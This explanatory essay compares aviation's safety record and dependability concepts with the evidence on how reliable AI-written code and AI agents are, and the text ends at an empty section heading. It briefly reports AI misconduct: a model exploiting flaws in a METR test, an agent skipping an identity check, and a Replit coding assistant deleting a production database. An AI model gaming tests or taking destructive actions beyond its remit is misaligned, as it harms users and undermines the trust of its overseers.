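# Aviation Safety as a Guide to Judging the Reliability of AI-Written Software

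## What it means for a technology to work and to be dependable

In engineering, dependability is the extent to which people have good reason to trust a system to do its job. The term comes from computing, where Jean-Claude Laprie, a French computer scientist, introduced it in the 1980s while an international working group was trying to agree on the vocabulary of fault-tolerant machines. Rushby (1994), in *Critical System Properties*, explains that the new word let engineers avoid the narrow technical meanings that "reliability" already had.

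AI-written software is ordinary program code that an AI system has produced, such as a payroll program or the code behind a website. (A trained model that runs inside a product, for instance to steer a car, raises different questions.) AI systems now write much of the world's new code, and people often argue that it can be trusted because it runs. Civil aviation is a good test of that reasoning. Aeroplanes first flew under power in 1903, but it took decades of engineering, regulation and accident investigation before an ordinary passenger could board one without much thought.

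### Faults, failures and the rest of the vocabulary

Suppose a hospital pharmacy has a small program that displays a dose when a pharmacist enters a child's weight and the name of a drug. The code, whether written by a human or an AI, treats every weight as kilograms, but one ward still has an old scale that reports pounds.

The mistake in the code is a fault, meaning a defect that can cause a failure. It usually has no effect, because nearly all weights arrive in kilograms. But when the ward with the old scale sends the number 44 for a child who weighs 44 pounds, or about 20 kilograms, the program reads it as kilograms and calculates a dose for a child more than twice as heavy. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, has been the standard reference since 2004. It calls the wrong number inside the machine an error, and uses the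 word failure only when the service that reaches the user departs from correct service. Many errors never cause a failure. If the pharmacist cancels the order before a dose appears, no failure has occurred, but the fault is still in the code and can cause another error.

Avižienis and colleagues call a service correct when it does what the system is for, and the written specification may describe that purpose badly. Suppose the hospital's specification never mentioned pounds. The program then conforms to the specification and passes every test derived from it, but the child still gets more than double the right dose. By their definitions, this is a failure caused by a fault in the specification. They concede that people may dispute such failures and may recognise them only from the consequences.

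Reliability is the probability of operating without failure for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. If a program fails whenever a weight is in pounds, and this happens at random in one request in 10,000, its chance of getting through 1,000 requests without a failure is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90 per cent. For 10,000 requests, it is about 37 per cent. In a hospital where one request in 20 uses pounds, the identical program's chance of getting through even 100 requests drops to about 0.6 per cent. A reliability figure is therefore close to meaningless without the operating conditions, meaning the range and frequency of inputs and circumstances that a system meets in real use.

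A program does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state, but probability is still the only way to express the uncertainty about when use will uncover a fault. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) explains that this uncertainty arises because nobody knows which faults remain in a program or which inputs will come next.

Availability is readiness for correct service when someone wants it. A system can easily have high availability and low reliability, or the reverse. A dose program that crashes once an hour and restarts within a second is available 99.97 per cent of the time, yet it will hardly ever get through a shift without failing. One that runs for fifty weeks without a failure and then shuts down for a two-week upgrade is very reliable but only about 96 per cent available.

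Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by comparing the harm with the benefit of normal service. A failure is minor if the two are of similar size, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater or beyond comparison. For example, a software crash that makes a pharmacist use a pocket calculator is minor, but an error that doubles the dose of a heart drug is catastrophic if it kills the patient, as it may.

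Dependability covers all of these, together with integrity (nobody has improperly altered the dose table) and ease of repair (an engineer can add a box for units without breaking something else). Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions. The older one is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. The newer one is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They added the newer definition because nearly every system fails sometimes, and engineers needed a way to decide whether a system that has failed is still dependable.

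### Two claims

"It works" means that a system has succeeded under some conditions, and one good demonstration is enough to prove it. By that standard, the Wright brothers' aeroplane worked on 17 December 1903, when it made four flights, the longest of 59 seconds, even though a gust of wind wrecked it later the same day.

A claim that a system is dependable should state how often the system fails, under which conditions, how bad the failures are, and what evidence supports those answers. The first three requirements come from Avižienis and colleagues, who require a dependability specification to state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for a given environment of use. The need for evidence comes from the word "justifiably" in the older definition. If nobody has any information about a system, its users have no grounds for trusting it, even if it never fails.

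A failure rate also needs a denominator, which engineers call exposure. This is the amount of use over which they count failures, such as flights, hours or code changes. Ten failures in a year would be a poor record for a program that handled a hundred requests but an excellent one for a program that handled a billion. Evidence for a reliability claim may come from testing, mathematical analysis of the code, or service experience, which is the record a design builds up in real use. The higher the stakes, the lower the failure rate needs to be. An app that sorts holiday photographs could fail every week without bothering its users much. Ultra-high reliability means a failure rate below about one in ten million per hour, and the most critical aircraft systems must be more reliable still. For software-based flight controls in civil airliners, Littlewood and Strigini give the usual requirement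 as a probability of catastrophic failure of one in a billion per hour.

A complete claim about the pharmacy program might be that, in hospitals where every scale reports kilograms, it displays a wrong dose at most once in a million requests, and no dose is more than 10 per cent out. The claim would also cite its evidence, five million logged requests that pharmacists rechecked. Someone could show this claim to be false, whereas "the dose program works" is much harder to refute because a single correct dose makes it true.

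A technology can be said to work at almost any failure rate short of total failure. In software, success in one case is also a poor guide to similar cases. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can often extrapolate from trouble-free operation of a mechanical or electrical system to a similar situation, but usually cannot do this with digital systems. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that handles the inputs 9 and 11 correctly may still fail on 10.

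It is still useful to know that a technology has worked. A first success can show that the technology is possible, and a long run of successes begins to show how dependable it is, provided that somebody recorded the exposure, the conditions and the failures.

### Some awkward cases

A system can be reliable and still unsafe. Suppose the dose program fails once in ten million requests, and the failure is a hundredfold overdose. Its reliability figure would be excellent, because reliability counts failures without weighing their severity. Rushby notes that a system can also do serious harm while operating correctly, if its requirements were flawed. If the hospital's approved dose table is wrong for newborns, a program that follows the table exactly will produce the wrong dose for every newborn without ever violating its specification. Anyone who quotes a reliability figure for software should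 therefore say whether failures were judged against the specification or the purpose. This matters for AI-written code because a program can match a badly worded request exactly.

Other systems are safe because they often stop. If the dose program were rewritten to display nothing whenever a weight lacked a unit or looked odd for the child's age, half the requests might come back blank, and the pharmacist would have to work out those doses by hand. The program would be safer than before but much less useful. Avižienis and colleagues note that availability and safety can conflict, so designers have to trade one against the other.

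But stopping is safe only where something else can take over. A pharmacist can fall back on a calculator, but an airliner in cruise has to keep flying. Rushby describes requirements of the form "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe", under which a system must stay fully operational through two failures and may drop to a merely safe state on the third. For example, an aircraft control surface might lock in its neutral position once its control signals no longer show a clear majority. Fallbacks can also weaken over time. After ten years with the dose program, the pharmacy may have nobody left who can do the arithmetic quickly. Littlewood and Strigini saw a fallback weaken in air traffic control, where the software had traditionally been regarded as not safety-critical because controllers could take over by hand. Rising traffic was eroding their ability to do so.

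A system can also be wrong in the same way every time. The pounds fault is an example, because, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, a program that has failed on a particular input will keep failing on it until somebody removes the fault. This consistency is easy to mistake for reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a consistency score that gives full marks to an AI agent that fails a task on every attempt. Consistent failure does have practical value, since an engineer who can reproduce a failure has a fair chance of finding its cause, and users can work around an error they know about.

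The drawback is that every copy of the program has the same fault, so three copies set up to check one another would agree on the wrong dose. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts or copies fail for one shared reason. A failure that is repeatable in principle can also be hard to repeat in practice. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive, appearing only under rare combinations of internal state and outside request that engineers struggle to recreate.

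### The writer, the program and the process

People who disagree about whether AI coding is reliable are often judging different things. Some are judging the AI that writes the code, some the program it produced, and others the whole process of writing, checking and releasing software. Aviation has a separate approval for the equivalent of each.

| What people judge in AI coding | Aviation's counterpart | What the aviation approval covers |
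|---|---|---|
| The AI that writes the code | Licensed pilot | The knowledge and skill of one person |
| The program | Certified aircraft type | A design, whoever drew it |
| Writing, checking and release | Approved factory | The ability to turn out aircraft that match the approved design |

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the requirements for entering service. In aviation, it applies to the aircraft type. A pilot's licence cannot replace it, because a pilot's skill does not make a bad design airworthy. Even with a good design, careless manufacturing can produce an aircraft that is not airworthy.

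Evidence about AI coding can be sorted in the same way. A model's score on a coding test is evidence about the writer, a count of wrong doses per million requests is evidence about the program, and the share of changes that a team later has to undo is a typical measure of the process. The difference matters when judging Claude Code, the coding tool of the AI company Anthropic. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post on the company's published account, reports that the number of changes the team merged into the product more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40 per cent. That is good news about the process, but it doesn't show how often Claude Code fails for its users, or how well the AI would do alone, since tests and reviewers check its drafts before release. Even the number of reversals may have gone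 up, since twice as many changes at 60 per cent of the old rate would mean a fifth more reversals.

Some of the aviation counterparts are only loose matches. A pilot operates the aircraft, but a coding AI typically writes a program and plays no part in running it, so it is more like a design engineer. Avižienis and colleagues list human developers and development tools as separate sources of faults, and an AI coding agent resembles both in some ways.

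The factory is the part of aviation that least resembles a coding process. An aircraft factory makes physical copies of one approved design, and its typical mistakes are departures from that design. Software can be copied almost perfectly at almost no cost. Littlewood and Strigini describe software as "pure design", so every change a coding process releases, sometimes several times a day, is a change to the design itself.

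### How much code AI writes, and how much of it people check

AI agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40 per cent of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. GitHub hosts a large part of the world's software projects, and a pull request is a proposed change to a project that awaits approval. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which reports GitHub's own figures, gives the September total as 110 million. The percentages cover only how changes began, so they don't measure how much of the finished code AI wrote.

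The proportion is higher at Anthropic, where Claude models write about 80 per cent of merged code, according to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. The figure for Claude Code itself is roughly 90 per cent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic merged around 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026).

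People cannot read all of that closely, and some teams have stopped trying. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the team's goal as spending as little human time on review as possible without increasing the number of reversals or incidents. Automated checks and AI reviewers examine the changes, and a classifier then decides how much human approval each one needs, if any, based on its risk. The developer Simon Willison reported that, as of July 2026, critical changes still got a manual review, while the team relied increasingly on automated review for the product's outer layers.

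Practice elsewhere looks less settled. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In it, 47 per cent said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code the same agents wrote, and only 14 per cent said that their organisations have clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so its results call for some caution. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports an increased burden on reviewers, based on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at one large software company. Developers there who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, and the human reviewer's job was shifting towards questions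 of design and intent.

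## Why success at a task does not establish reliability

A team that no longer reads most of its code closely has to trust something else, often the AI's record of success. The usual reasoning is that people can rely on the AI because its success rate at the task is high and rises with each new model.

"The AI completes the task" normally means that it produced an acceptable result once, from one wording of the request. A second run may go differently. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University give the example of an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and refuses it twice. In another example, an agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller had the booking reference. A test that checked only the booking would count this as a success. Even the count of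 successes can be doubtful. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

Agents that behave very differently can have the same success rate, because the rate is an average. An agent with a rate of 60 per cent may solve the same 60 tasks in every hundred each time, or it may solve any given task on six attempts out of ten. The first is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. The average also does not measure how serious the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that both succeed 80 per cent of the time, one of which sometimes misnames a folder while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. The success rate also holds only for the conditions of the test.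 An agent that books the right flight when the request says "Friday morning" may book the wrong one when it says "Friday AM".

People's ability to rely on an agent depends partly on spotting bad results before acting on them. If an agent reported low confidence whenever it was about to fail, a person could check those cases and accept the rest. Without such a signal, someone has to check everything or accept the failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average accuracy on a benchmark measures only capability. They add that changing the model, prompt or tool can invalidate the evidence for a reliability claim. This is a problem for an argument that relies on every new model being better than the last.

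### One success in eight, and eight in eight

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 90 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 minus 0.1 to the power of 8, or 99.999999 per cent. The chance that all eight succeed is 0.9 to the power of 8, or about 43 per cent. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k.

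The at-least-one figure is appropriate when somebody can easily recognise a good attempt. A mathematician who wants a proof that a computer can check loses only computing time on seven bad ones. For code, the figure's usefulness depends on how well the tests identify a correct draft. If all eight drafts of the pharmacy's dose program have the pounds fault and no test covers it, any of them can still pass. The all-eight figure suits an agent that answers customers, since every attempt affects somebody. Pan and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report this figure.

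Both figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent. If an agent always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, then on a task picked at random it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and the same chance of succeeding all eight times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a real case between this and full independence. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, it has about a 67 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts and a 33 per cent chance of eight successes. With independent attempts at the same average success rate of 50 per cent, those chances would be 99.6 and 0.4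 per cent.

Reliability is harder to achieve when each step of a job depends on the one before. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a job of eight steps succeeds 43 per cent of the time, and a job of 20 steps only 12 per cent. For a 20-step job to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each step must succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time. For a 100-step job, each step must succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

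This calculation understates the success rate of an agent that can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose a test catches nine failed steps in ten, and the agent gets one more attempt at each, again with a 90 per cent chance of success. Success per step rises to 98.1 per cent, and the agent completes the eight-step job correctly about 86 per cent of the time. Programming suits AI agents partly because compilers and tests expose many mistakes within seconds. But in this example the test misses more than half of the remaining failures, so the agent would continue without knowing about them.

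### The Princeton study

In a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure what an average success rate misses. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, and chose four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way under identical conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps performing steadily when conditions change. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how rarely it breaks rules and how little harm follows when it does.

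Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

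Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded every request in five ways, made tools fail at random one time in five, and changed data formats, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules, and how badly.

The outcome-consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task solved in four of five runs scores 0.36, and so does a task solved in one of five, because the formula measures only whether the runs agree. A task solved in three of five runs scores 0.04, and one with five identical results scores 1. The formula comes from the variance of pass-or-fail results, p(1 − p), and equals 1 minus that variance divided by its maximum of 0.25. When p is 0.8, the variance is 0.16, or 64 per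 cent of the maximum, which leaves a score of 0.36.

Five runs are a small sample. An agent with a true success rate of 90 per cent on a task will pass all five runs 59 per cent of the time, and so get a perfect consistency score for that task.

The paper's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists each agent's scores on all twelve metrics. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

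| Dimension | Metric | What earns a high score | Lowest and highest of the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The same result on every run | 0.55, 0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Similar kinds of action on every run | 0.77, 0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Actions in a similar order | 0.58, 0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Similar cost and effort | 0.68, 0.81 |
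| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy that holds up when tools fail | 0.81, 1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy that holds up when formats change | 0.82, 1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy that holds up when requests are reworded | 0.76, 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Confidence that matches the success rate | 0.36, 0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | 0.54, 0.75 |
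| Predictability | Brier score | Good calibration and discrimination together | 0.43, 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks with broken rules | 0.67, 0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | Little harm when the agent breaks a rule | 0.39, 0.88 |

An overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. The authors leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Their main finding is that reliability rose much less than accuracy over 24 months of new models. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80 per cent, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were moderately more reliable on the structured tasks of τ-bench, but barely more reliable on the open-ended tasks of GAIA. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

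The separate metrics are more informative than the average. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some had trouble when a request was reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of doing a task. Calibration improved a great deal, so recent models estimate their overall success rate fairly well, but they are much worse at identifying individual failures. The agent with the highest accuracy on the dashboard, 80 per cent, scored 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5, so its confidence was almost useless for deciding which answers to check.

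The headline comparison partly reflects how the scores are calculated. An agent that fails at nearly everything is very consistent, so weak models start with high consistency scores. The least accurate agent, at 16.7 per cent, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Two of the three robustness metrics are also near their maximum. As a share of the possible improvement, the distance from the lowest score to the highest is 76 per cent for accuracy and 58 per cent for reliability, which is still a gap but a smaller one than in the headline comparison.

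The study is also limited to a single software setup for each benchmark, and the authors left coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to later work. Neither benchmark specifically tests writing software, and both judge an agent while it works. For AI-written software, the results are therefore evidence about the agent that writes it, and an inconsistent agent may still produce one good program.

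Before publishing the final version, the authors closed three routes by which agents could reach the answers to the GAIA benchmark, including copies posted online. They also corrected the outcome-consistency formula, which in an earlier draft gave zero to every task with any disagreement between runs.

In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released the stronger Claude Fable 5.2. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both of these and four other models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee. These results are evidence about the quality of the work, but they do not show whether the newest models have become more consistent or better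 at flagging their own failures.

### Task length at 50 and 80 per cent success

METR's time horizon shows more directly how much the required success rate matters. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and METR reads the 80 per cent horizon off the same curve. Both horizons measure task difficulty in human time, and the agent usually works several times faster than a human.

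In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time at tasks of that length. Its 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent cut the length of the tasks by a factor of about 5.5.

Horizons have since grown quickly, and so has the uncertainty about them. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The next version, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take humans. METR warned that figures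 above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). For the update, METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, which calls for judgement. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

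METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, let alone one for 99.9 per cent. It says that measuring such a horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

GPT-5's two figures can be used to calculate what the fitted curve would imply at higher success rates. The odds of success are even at 50 per cent and four to one at 80 per cent, so each fourfold increase in the odds divides the task length by about 5.5. At 99 per cent, or odds of 99 to 1, the task length would be about 29 seconds. At 99.9 per cent, or odds of 999 to 1, it would be a little under two seconds.

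The two-second figure should not be taken literally. METR (2026) notes that its curve has only two parameters and cannot fit the top and bottom separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80 per cent horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. In that range, which includes GPT-5's 25-minute horizon, a small change in success rate can change the horizon greatly. The 99.9 per cent horizon must be shorter than the 50 per cent one, probably by a large factor that nobody has measured.

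The tasks are also tidier than most work, because METR designs them to be self-contained and scorable by computer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80 per cent horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's equivalent. The exact multiples are uncertain because the extrapolation relies on a separate index of capability, but differences this large are hard to explain by error alone.

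Requiring 99.9 per cent reliability is not excessive. Anthropic merges more than 30,000 changes a day, and even at 99.9 per cent, about 30 of them would be bad.

### Whether enough capability brings reliability with it

One objection is that these problems are temporary. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can state full confidence every time and be right. On this view, anyone who wants reliability should wait for better models.

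METR's data partly support the objection. METR found very similar trends in time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success, and expects the same at higher levels. If the 99.9 per cent horizon started at GPT-5's two seconds and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach one hour after about 11 doublings, or a little over three years. The two-second figure is an extrapolation and the trend may not last, but the example shows why a short horizon today is weak evidence that horizons will still be short in 2029.

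Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection is correct only as accuracy approaches 100%. They argue that current agents are far from that level and will stay far from it on benchmarks, because researchers keep writing harder ones. Two agents with the same accuracy can also differ in ways that matter, such as whether their failures fall on a fixed set of tasks, where engineers can find and fix them.

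In *New Paper*, a blog post about the earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan are more open about how they could be wrong. They accept that a high enough success rate would make the other measures unimportant, and put the threshold for high-stakes unsupervised work at 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

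The objection is stronger than "only in the limit" suggests, because average accuracy sets a minimum for outcome consistency well before accuracy reaches 100 per cent. If an agent's average success rate is a, its score on the Princeton formula is at least (2a − 1)². The minimum is 0.36 at 80 per cent accuracy, 0.81 at 95 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. The point about harder benchmarks is also weak for anyone with a fixed job to do. A hospital that needs a dose program this year will need much the same program next year, and a harder benchmark won't make it harder to write.

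The reply is stronger on the other dimensions. High accuracy on one wording of a set of tasks does not guarantee high accuracy on other wordings, or on tasks missing from the benchmark. It also does not limit how severe the failures are. One failure in a thousand may be a misnamed folder or a deleted production database, and an AI coding assistant from the company Replit has already deleted such a database. People also tend to give better agents longer jobs with less supervision, so those agents need a higher success rate.

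Progress need not be slow even if each tenfold cut in failures is as hard as the last. If each cut took two years, an agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time today would reach 99.999 per cent in six years. The authors' doubts may prove right, but their study could not settle the question, because an agent at 99.999 per cent would fail about once in 100,000 attempts, and each agent in the study made 955 attempts at the original tasks.

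## Aviation's accident rates and the safety targets drawn from them

Airlines have the very long record needed to measure a failure that happens once in 100,000 attempts. In 2025 they had eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or about one in 4.8 million, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association.

### From flying to flying safely

In September 1908, less than five years after the Wright brothers' first flights, Orville Wright crashed while demonstrating an aeroplane to the US Army, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, became the first person to die in a powered aeroplane crash. Ten years later the US Post Office started carrying mail by air. More than 30 of its pilots died in the nine years before it handed the work to private contractors. Most of the mail arrived, but the service was too dangerous for carrying passengers.

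The early jets were dangerous by today's standards. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average rate of fatal accidents for each. The final average was 2.45 per million flights for the earliest jets, such as the Comet and the Boeing 707, and 1.11 for the generation that followed. By 2025 the average was 0.14 for jets with electronic cockpit displays and 0.04 for the newest generation, whose computers help keep the aircraft within safe limits. Over a career of 15,000 flights, a pilot would have about a 3.6 per cent chance of a fatal accident at the highest of these rates and about a 0.06 per cent chance at the lowest.

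Airbus gives new technology much of the credit for the newer jets' lower accident rates. It has an interest in doing so because its aircraft made 79 per cent of the newest generation's flights in 2025. The average rates also come from different decades, so the newer jets benefited from better training and regulation as well as better computers.

Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has spent decades calculating the risk to passengers. The table below, based on MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, gives the approximate number of passenger deaths per billion commercial flight boardings worldwide.

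| Period | Deaths per billion boardings |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 2,900 |
| 1978–87 | 1,300 |
| 1988–97 | 770 |
| 1998–2007 | 370 |
| 2008–17 | 130 |
| 2018–22 | 73 |

The risk of dying on a flight fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century, from one death per 350,000 boardings to one per 13.7 million, even though air travel already worked well at the start of that period.

The latest figure, for 2025, is slightly worse at 78 deaths per billion passengers, or one in about 12.8 million, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. But the Flight Safety Foundation reports that 260 of the year's 387 deaths came from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June. Without that crash, the figure would have been about one in 39 million. Because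 a single accident can triple the result, one year is too short to show a trend.

### What counts as an accident

ICAO, IATA, Airbus and the American manufacturer Boeing published accident counts for 2025, and no two of them agree. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) is the latest edition of a report the company has published every year since 1969.

| Who counted | Which flights | Flights in 2025 | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Air India crash |
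|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled flights by aeroplanes over 5,700 kg | 38 million | 85 | 4 | Included |
| IATA | Commercial passenger and cargo flights by jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg | 38.7 million | 51 | 8 | Included |
| Boeing | Commercial jets over 27,216 kg, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union | 33.1 million | 36 | 3 | Left out |
| Airbus | Western-built jets with more than 40 seats; only fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft | 35.2 million | 6 | 3 | Left out |

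Boeing and Airbus left the year's deadliest crash out of their counts because both companies exclude crashes whose cause investigators have not yet established. They may add it later, but until they do, both counts will omit its 260 deaths.

The other differences come from definitions. ICAO counts serious injuries in turbulence as accidents, while Boeing excludes them unless somebody dies. IATA counts an event without a death only if it destroys the aircraft or causes major structural damage costing more than $1 million or 10 per cent of the aircraft's value, whichever is lower. IATA has not adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, so less severe damage now qualifies, and IATA's accident rate understates the improvement in safety.

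Definitions also change. In 2023 IATA began to include accidents that kill only people on the ground or in another aircraft, and it revised the definition again in 2025. IATA recalculated the figures for older years so that readers can compare them with recent ones, and its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) therefore warns that its figures do not exactly match those in earlier editions.

Some exclusions are harder to defend. Albright (2023), a pilot who writes about flight safety, used to repeat a manufacturer's claim that his business jet was ready to fly 99.7 per cent of the time, which matched his own record of two missed trips in 600. His next aircraft missed trips because of temporary restrictions on its anti-icing and flight control systems, but the manufacturer classed these as weather problems, so none counted against the aircraft. A software team could improve its record just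 as easily by classing every failure on an unusual input as a user error.

### Per flight, per hour or per mile

Suppose one airline makes a million one-hour flights of 300 miles, another makes a million ten-hour flights of 5,000 miles, and each has one fatal accident. The two are equally safe per flight, but the long-haul airline looks ten times safer per hour and about 17 times safer per mile.

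The per-flight figure is usually the fairest for passengers, because most of the danger comes near the ground. According to Boeing's figures for 2016 to 2025, landing takes up 1 per cent of a typical 90-minute flight but accounts for 35 per cent of fatal accidents, while cruising takes up 57 per cent of the flight and accounts for 10 per cent of fatal accidents. A longer flight mostly adds cruising time, so it covers many more miles with little extra risk.

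Barnett (2019) points out in *Airline Safety* that death counts also depend on how full the aircraft was. If a Boeing 737 hits a mountain and everyone aboard dies, the toll is 150 if the aircraft was full and 50 if it was one-third full, but the crash is equally bad news about safety either way. One solution is to weight each crash by the share of passengers who died. If a million flights include one crash that kills everyone aboard and another that kills a tenth of those aboard, the death risk per flight is 1.1 in a million.

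Barnett came to prefer risk per boarding because passengers do not choose flights at random. Between 2008 and 2017, flights with fatal accidents carried an average of 62 passengers, compared with 102 for all scheduled flights. Risk per flight therefore overstated the danger to a typical passenger.

These measures can all be correct at once. IATA counted about one accident per 760,000 flights in 2025, and about one fatal accident per 4.8 million. Weighted by the share of people aboard who died, the risk was about one in 5.9 million flights. ICAO's figure for each passenger was one in 12.8 million. A writer could pick the first figure to alarm people or the last to reassure them.

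Hours are still a sensible measure for some purposes. The International Federation of Airworthiness argues that time of exposure to risk relates best to people's lives, and it makes flying easier to compare with other activities. An hourly rate also suits a part that can fail at any moment, such as a pump. For flight controls, though, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests a rate per flight, since a dangerous failure is most likely at take-off or landing.

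They recommend choosing the measure to suit the system. An emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor needs a low probability of failing when called on, while a ticket-booking system mainly needs to be available. The same goes for AI-written software. For the pharmacy program, the natural measure is wrong doses per dose displayed. A program that restores backups may run once in three years, so its hourly failure rate would look excellent even if every restore had failed. Failures per code change are useful to the manager of a coding team but not much use to a patient, because one bad change may affect nobody or every dose in the country.

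### How an average can hide a dangerous newcomer

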